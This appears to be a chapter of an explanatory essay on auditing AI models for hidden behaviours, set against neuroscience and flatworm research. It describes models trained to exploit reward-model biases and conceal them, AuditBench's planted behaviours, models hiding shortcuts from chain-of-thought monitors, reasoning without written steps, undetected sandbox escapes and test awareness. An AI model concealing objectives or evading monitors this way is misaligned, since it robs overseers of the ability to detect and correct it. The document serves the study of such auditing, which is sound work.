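To compare channels, researchers need a model whose hidden state they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them how it was trained.

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever *reward models* score highly. A reward model is a program that scores answers. Developers often use one to train a language model, and it can have faults. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 such faults. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the faults and to conceal that it was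 doing so. A team could therefore notice chocolate in an omelette recipe and still miss the model's objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this model relied crucially on access to its training data. The training data is unusually informative here because anyone who searched it for "reward model" could find the Oxford documents.

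The human exercise can't be repeated with people who know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. If the attempts were independent, four of them would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so picking out the right answer was probably difficult too. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data helped the agents most. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same model, so they may perform worse on a new one.

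The interpretability tools depended partly on the training data. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on other texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have helped largely by letting agents search the training data.

They therefore repeated the exercise with a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder trained only on general text. Agents with the natural language version could find the objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder picked out chocolate but not the idea of a biased reward model, and it didn't help agents find the objective.

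Two details make this result less useful as a guide to unfamiliar models. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a reward-model feature there. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. An investigator without that earlier work could have chosen the right channel and still missed the objective. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it.

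Access to more data did not always help either. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some of the models favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

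The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers added one of two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind used only example answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger kind also included admissions as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours, two ways of training them in and two kinds of concealment training make 56 combinations.

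Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that models trained on documents revealed the behaviour in about 51% of answers to prompts designed to draw it out before concealment training, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. The stronger concealment training reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another program judged at least one guess correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. Every set let the agent hold ordinary conversations with the model, and 12 of the 13 added one more tool.

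| Tools | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, with a program that writes many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, with a program that gets the model to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, with a program that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, with transcripts from an automated test called Petri | 30.9% |
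| Conversation, with steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three most successful tools, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the model under study on all of them and returns the results. None of the three uses activations. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, the same methods succeeded in only 34.5–35.0% of runs, about as often as ordinary conversation.

A model trained on documents tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so the best tool partly recovers the training data through the outputs. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and each of the four training combinations has 14 models, so its rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%.

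Five set-ups let the agent read or change activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, a logit lens and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Behaviour trained in through | Concealment training | Average effect of the activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% |
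| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Results varied widely between the tools in these averages. On the models in the first row, steering towards honesty scored about 11 points below ordinary conversation, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The activation oracle was among the best of them. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Agents identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. The autoencoder had shown features for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools that generate many prompts did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 each.

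The design also put the tools that read activations at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle each used one layer and the same 50 general prompts. The agent could not choose others, but it could give suggestions to the tools that generate prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic, activations recorded in other conversations may contain no trace of it. AuditBench therefore doesn't show how well agents would do if they could record activations during conversations they had chosen.

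### Why useful evidence went unused

Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour, but agents failed to use it. One of the three causes Sheshadri and colleagues found was that agents neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where agents had the basic text-completion tool, they never used it. When they could supply the first words of an answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

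The agents also spent time on misleading evidence. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those. Agents that read summaries of the Petri transcripts questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that had only ordinary conversation, and half of those given the summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri. The transcripts raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for another, a concern for animal welfare.

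Agents also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

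This difficulty helps explain why a tool can do well in a simple test and still fail in an investigation. In one such test, the judge knew the hidden behaviour and had to decide whether the tool's output pointed to it. In the investigation, the agent had to work out an unknown behaviour from the same output, which is much harder. An investigator choosing between channels for an unfamiliar system should therefore test each channel with people or agents who don't know the answer.

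With ten guesses, the agent could also be right by luck. Running it on the original Llama model and scoring its guesses against all 14 behaviours would show how often this happens. A recording with no commands is a similar control in the tests for awareness.

### Finding a behaviour by teaching it

Some flatworms that showed no memory after regrowing their heads appeared to relearn a task faster than untrained worms. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a similar idea on language models. *Finetuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They finetune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but adjust only a random fraction of the weights that they would normally train. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, this limited training should be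 enough to make it appear widely. They measure the effect as a ratio:

R = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p) / (strength after training all)

The fraction matters. If it is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model does.

Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers, along with a matching control for each that lacked the behaviour. They tried ten ways of drawing out the behaviour through prompts alone, and the models and controls showed it at indistinguishable rates. After they trained 5% of the weights, each of the five models showed the behaviour more strongly than its control.

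They then tested seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. All seven had been trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the combination that agents found hardest to investigate in the Llama versions. Training 10–20% of the weights distinguished all seven from the original Qwen model, even though the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour rather than direct demonstrations of it. For example, the examples for the model that was sceptical about AI regulation argued for rapid deployment of advanced AI.

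The result doesn't mean that finetuning is better than the tools in AuditBench, because Kane and colleagues chose examples knowing roughly what each model was hiding, while the AuditBench agents had to name the behaviour without that knowledge. Kane and colleagues also selected models that showed their behaviour clearly before finetuning, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic investigation. Finetuning is best suited to checking a specific suspicion.

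They also tried it on behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, expresses apparent distress after several exchanges, while two similar models do not. Training 15–25% of the weights was enough to elicit this behaviour in Gemma but not in the others. Another Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, and a large search of prompts had found neither behaviour in the model.

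Those last two behaviours are not ideal controls because developers usually train models to avoid them, so they might take more training to bring out even if the model had some tendency towards them. Harmless behaviours make better controls, and Kane and colleagues used two with Gemma: answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Gemma needed at least 25% of its weights to learn these as fully as it did with all its weights, compared with 5% for distress. But some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, so the best comparison would use the same behaviour in models that differ only in whether they have it, as in the first experiment.

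### What planted behaviours can show

Researchers can train a chosen behaviour into a network to create known positive cases, which an investigator lacks for a patch of frog skin, and can use harmless models as negative cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The false-positive rate remains very uncertain with so few harmless models, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they were doing.

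A method that fails to find planted behaviours probably can't safely rule out similar natural ones. Success is harder to interpret. Finetuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually over training. The AuditBench agents also knew there was a planted behaviour to find, whereas someone examining a new model doesn't know whether it has one hidden behaviour, several or none.

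Success rates depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with the milder concealment that were trained on documents, but in 22.2% on models with the stronger concealment that were trained on conversations. Nobody knows which of these planted behaviours, if either, resembles one that arises by itself. An investigator can therefore have more confidence in a tool that works on all four kinds of model than in one with a high average success rate.

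In one natural case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of the model's activations referred to that language well before the answer began, often before anything in the text suggested it. This led them to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. But the strange answers had already shown that something was wrong, so we can learn little from this case about how often the method would find a problem nobody had noticed. Researchers could test that by leaving a known fault of this kind in a model's ordinary training data and asking auditors who don't know about it to examine the finished model.

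## Where the comparison with living systems breaks down

An auditor can read every number a language model computes and still miss a fault in the model. Many neuroscientists expect that enough data about the brain would eventually let us understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this expectation on a machine that engineers already understand completely.

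### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, with slight changes, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches. This was enough to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours: starting the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each transistor in turn and checked which games still started.

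| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| None of the games started | 1,560 |
| Some games started and others didn't | 385 |

Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one of the three games, but none of them is specialised for that game. The chip's transistors carry out small steps that any program may use, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose that only Donkey Kong has to carry a digit at a certain position in a sum as it starts. Removing a transistor from that part of the adding circuit would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running, but it would also stop any other program that needed the same carry. It would be correct to say that Donkey Kong needs this transistor, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would give a misleading idea of what it does.

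Recording from the chip was no more helpful. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light. Their function, however, was not directly related to brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed others, including an obvious one during Pitfall.

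Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables, but the pair could recognise them only because they had 25 known signals for comparison, and finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Brains differ from processors in many ways, so the study doesn't show that the same methods fail on brains. Jonas and Kording also recorded only the start of three games, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. They suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated one simple operation, such as the same sum. An investigator can arrange this far more easily for a machine than for an animal, since few natural behaviours use only one kind of computation.

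### Which numbers are the variables

Engineers have an agreed description of the chip in terms of instructions, registers and adders. Nobody has an equivalent description of a large neural network, and the activations don't supply one. Suppose h is the list of activations that one layer passes to the next, and W is the table of weights that the next layer applies to it. If R is any rotation and Rᵀ is its reverse, then:

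(W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h

The investigator could therefore rotate the activations, adjust the weights to compensate, and get a network that behaves identically although every number in the recording has changed. As with the flatworm's two electrodes, the recording doesn't show which axes are the real ones. Rotation does make a difference where a network processes each number separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. Individual units are better candidates for variables there, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

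The evidence that particular directions are variables is mixed. Replacing the feature for Texas with one for California changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, so some directions work as variables in at least some computations. But a dictionary of features can depend on how the researcher happened to build it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same part of a Llama model, changing only their random starting values. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% matched.

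A feature is a better candidate for a real variable if it appears in several independently trained dictionaries and if changing it alters the model's answers in the way you would expect from its name. Even then, it may be only one of several workable descriptions. Investigators can check how far to trust a method by first applying it to a system whose variables they know, as Jonas and Kording recommend.

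### Signs that a model could have learned from people

Behaviour is also harder to interpret in a language model than in an animal. A crab that guards an injured claw didn't learn to do so from descriptions of pain, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe pain, fear and intentions. The model can therefore reproduce the signs of these states whether or not it has them. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the *gaming problem*. It can arise without any attempt to deceive, because predicting human text and pleasing users are enough to produce the signs.

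Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a crab feels pain. She expects to see a certain sign 80% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the sign should raise her estimate to about 47%. For a language model, she might expect the same sign 95% of the time if it feels pain and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Starting from the same 10%, her estimate would rise only to about 10.5%, so the sign is almost no evidence of pain. A denial may be equally uninformative if developers have trained the model to deny having feelings.

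Trade-off tests are also harder to interpret in language models than in animals. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Keeling, Street, Birch and colleagues asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them that the highest-scoring option came with pain. Several models gave up points once the described pain was intense enough. A flatworm's trade-off between food and light at least shows that the worm combines the two, but a model's choice could simply reflect the many texts in which people accept a small loss to avoid severe pain.

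One reply is to train a model on text without any discussion of feelings and see whether it still produces the signs. If it did, that would be strong evidence, but much ordinary writing refers to feelings indirectly, and a model trained without that writing might not be able to say anything useful about them.

Another reply is to test whether a model's reports depend on its inner states in a way it couldn't have copied. Lindsey did this at Anthropic in 2025 by adding the activation pattern for a concept while a model was running and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation indicated which concept it was. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. The injection could have made the concept's name more likely without any noticing, but the model sometimes reported that something was unusual before it named the concept.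 This is evidence that a model can sometimes report on its own activations, but not that it feels anything, since a program could in principle monitor its activations without feeling.

The gaming problem is less serious for intentions than for feelings. If a model states an intention, the investigator can check whether it acts accordingly in situations where a model without that intention would act differently. Researchers can also plant a behaviour such as flattery in a model, as they did for AuditBench, and use it to test their methods, but nobody knows how to plant a feeling and confirm that it is there.

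### What happens when developers train on a channel

Biologists don't usually reward a flatworm for changing the voltage they measure in its tail, whereas developers constantly adjust models in response to what the models produce. These adjustments can change what a channel reveals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reading a model's written reasoning is a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave. It also warned that this opportunity might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

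Google later found an example in its own training, in a run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while the features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

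If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would therefore have come from the model writing less about each shortcut rather than mentioning fewer shortcuts.

The penalty gave the model two ways to improve its score. It could stop taking shortcuts and lose the points they earned, or stop writing about them and keep those points. In a comparable run, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before after the developers hid the reasoning from the scoring process. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, although the affected run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released.

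Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts only because they left evidence in the solutions. If the penalty had suppressed mentions of a preference that had no visible effect on the model's work, nothing in the outputs would have revealed the change. The investigator therefore needs to know whether developers have ever trained on the channel she is reading, and she should keep at least one channel out of training to check the others against.

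### Reasoning that is no longer written down

Written reasoning can also become less informative without a penalty, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

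The institute measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest problems earlier models could solve would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the same student about 40 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model itself answers faster. An investigator who reads only the written reasoning could therefore miss a calculation that would take a person pages of working.

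The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models do this without instructions. A model may also have the ability for some time before anyone tests for it. Cheng points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew how well it could control its reasoning, because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

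Part of the trend seems to come from general improvements in models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training with rewards, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI's researchers treat the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control writing as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

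Monitoring actions instead of reasoning also has limits. In another AISI experiment, models had to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model from an unnamed developer, which the institute calls DERWENT.

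The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused about as often in the weakest sandbox as in the others, it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs there. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The tests measured what the model could do when told to escape, so they don't show how likely it would be to try on its own.

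### Models that suspect a test

AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether somebody is monitoring them. People do this too, but a flatworm can't read about experiments, whereas models learn from material in which text about tests is common. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

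A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily change its behaviour, but if it does, the results mostly describe how it acts under suspicion. Suppose an investigator runs 1,000 tests and the model suspects nothing in 40 of them. If it misbehaves in 2% of unsuspecting runs, there is a 45% chance that none of those 40 will show any misbehaviour. More tests of the same kind would add unsuspecting runs only slowly, and those runs may also be unusual in other ways. It is usually better to make the tests more realistic, or to alter the activations that represent being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

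### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The familiar channels discussed so far reveal less than they appear to, but information can also travel through a channel that nobody thought to check. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example that Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. They prompted one model, the teacher, to show a trait such as an obsession with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. They then finetuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession, answering questions with phrases such as "Purrfect!"

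The effect is less mysterious if the two models start from the same weights. Imagine a tiny model with only two weights, a and b. Its tendency to mention cats depends on a, while the numbers it writes depend on a + b. The student starts with both weights at 0. The prompt affects the teacher as if it had raised a to 1, so the teacher's a + b is also 1. Training the student to write the same numbers has to raise its a + b to 1. Both weights influence the numbers equally, so ordinary training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's tendency to mention cats.

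If a model's numbers didn't depend on *a*, the same training would not change what it says about cats. This fits another of Cloud and colleagues' results, that the trait generally didn't pass between models with different base models. The channel therefore seems to work mainly between closely related models, and a person or an unrelated model reading the numbers would find no sign of the trait.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another group reported it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. That paper focuses on models with published weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works.

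Even if the effect depends on the finetuning method, it limits what an investigator can learn by searching training data, which was among the most useful channels for finding planted objectives. A search for "cat" would find nothing in the numbers. She could instead finetune one fresh copy of the student on the suspect data and another on numbers from an ordinary teacher, then compare how often each mentions cats.

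### Unplanned behaviour in sorting programs

Levin's group looked for unexpected behaviour in much simpler software. Sorting algorithms put a list in order, and students learn several in introductory programming courses. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, changed three of these so that each number moved itself according to a local rule, with no central program controlling the list. Under the "bubble" rule, for example, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if the neighbour is larger.

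The researchers then mixed numbers that followed different rules in the same list of 100. The lists still sorted themselves, but during sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster together, even though none of the rules refers to which rule a neighbour follows. They measured this clustering as the share of numbers whose neighbour followed the same rule, which should be about 50% if the rules are mixed at random.

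| Rules in the list | Highest clustering | Highest clustering when both groups followed the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 72% | 65% |
| Bubble and insertion | 65% | 61% |
| Selection and insertion | 69% | 57% |

The last column is the control, in which the labels differed but the rules didn't. Its values are above 50%, probably because clustering fluctuates and the researchers recorded the highest value in each run. The relevant comparison is therefore between the two columns, and it shows a real but modest effect. Even at 72%, knowing which rule one number follows would give only about 0.14 bits of information about which rule its neighbour follows.

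Zhang and colleagues also froze some of the numbers in place to test the effect of damage. The lists sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered, which the researchers call "delayed gratification". Under two of the three rules, this happened more often as more numbers were frozen. Under the bubble rule, the average score rose from 0.24 with none frozen to 0.37 with three. The researchers take this as a sign that the reordering was not just random, and regard it as a minimal form of problem-solving.

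Differences in speed between the sorting rules offer a simpler explanation for much of the clustering. Numbers following the selection rule needed about 1,100 swaps to sort a list, while those following the other two rules needed about 2,450 to 2,480. The faster numbers therefore reach their places first and gather there until the slower ones catch up. Zhang and colleagues tested this with lists in which each value appeared ten times, so that numbers with the same rule could stay together even after sorting. Clustering lasted to the end when one rule was faster than the other, but not when the two were about equally fast. The researchers accept that differences in speed could explain the result.

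The explanation doesn't mention competence, preference or goals. In the pseudonymous forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim repeats a related objection from Brett Hall's podcast. Once each number moves by its own rule, the program becomes a simulation of many interacting agents rather than the original algorithm. Researchers have known since at least John Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complicated patterns in such simulations. The post is a weak source, but the objection is sound, though limited, and it also applies to delayed gratification. When a number can't move to its usual place, the rule moves it to another, which causes the temporary loss of order.

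Zhang and colleagues agree that everything the lists do follows from their rules. But they reply that a behaviour that can be explained afterwards can still be hard to predict, and that ideas from the study of behaviour may help investigators look for it. The experiment supports the first part of this reply better than the second. People had used these algorithms for decades without describing the clustering, but the researchers didn't predict it from a theory of goals. They found it by measuring something the program wasn't designed to do. Investigators can do the same without accepting the vocabulary of goals.

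### What copies and resets make easier

Artificial systems also remove some of the worst difficulties of working with living ones. Durant and colleagues had to choose between staining a flatworm and seeing what it would do next. An investigator can copy a model exactly, then take one copy apart and let another keep running.

Copies also let her run much smaller experiments. Suppose the time a worm takes to settle in a dish varies between worms with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and a drug adds 1 minute. She would need about 250 treated worms and 250 untreated ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If she could test the same worm twice from the same starting point, once with the drug and once without, a single pair of runs would show the drug's effect on that worm. She can do this with a model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random,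 but she can fix the random choices or compare the probabilities directly. On some computers, rounding still causes small differences between runs, but this is a minor problem.

Repeated tests on a living cell could erase the memories the investigator is looking for. With a model, she can restore the original state after each test so that no test affects the next. But resetting doesn't remove what the model learned in training, including anything it learned about tests.

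She can also change any part of the system as often as she likes, but she can't try every combination of changes. Removing the chip's transistors one at a time takes 3,510 experiments for each game. Removing every possible pair would take about 6.2 million, and every set of three about 7.2 billion. A language model has far more parts, so she still has to decide which changes are worth making.

Ten thousand runs of one model are still observations of a single subject, like ten thousand recordings from the same worm. An investigator can use them to measure precisely what that model does, but not to learn whether the same training would produce the same state again. For that, she would have to train several models from different random starting weights. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the fly's visual system, but doing the same with a large language model would cost far more,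 so investigators usually have many copies of one model and very few independently trained ones.
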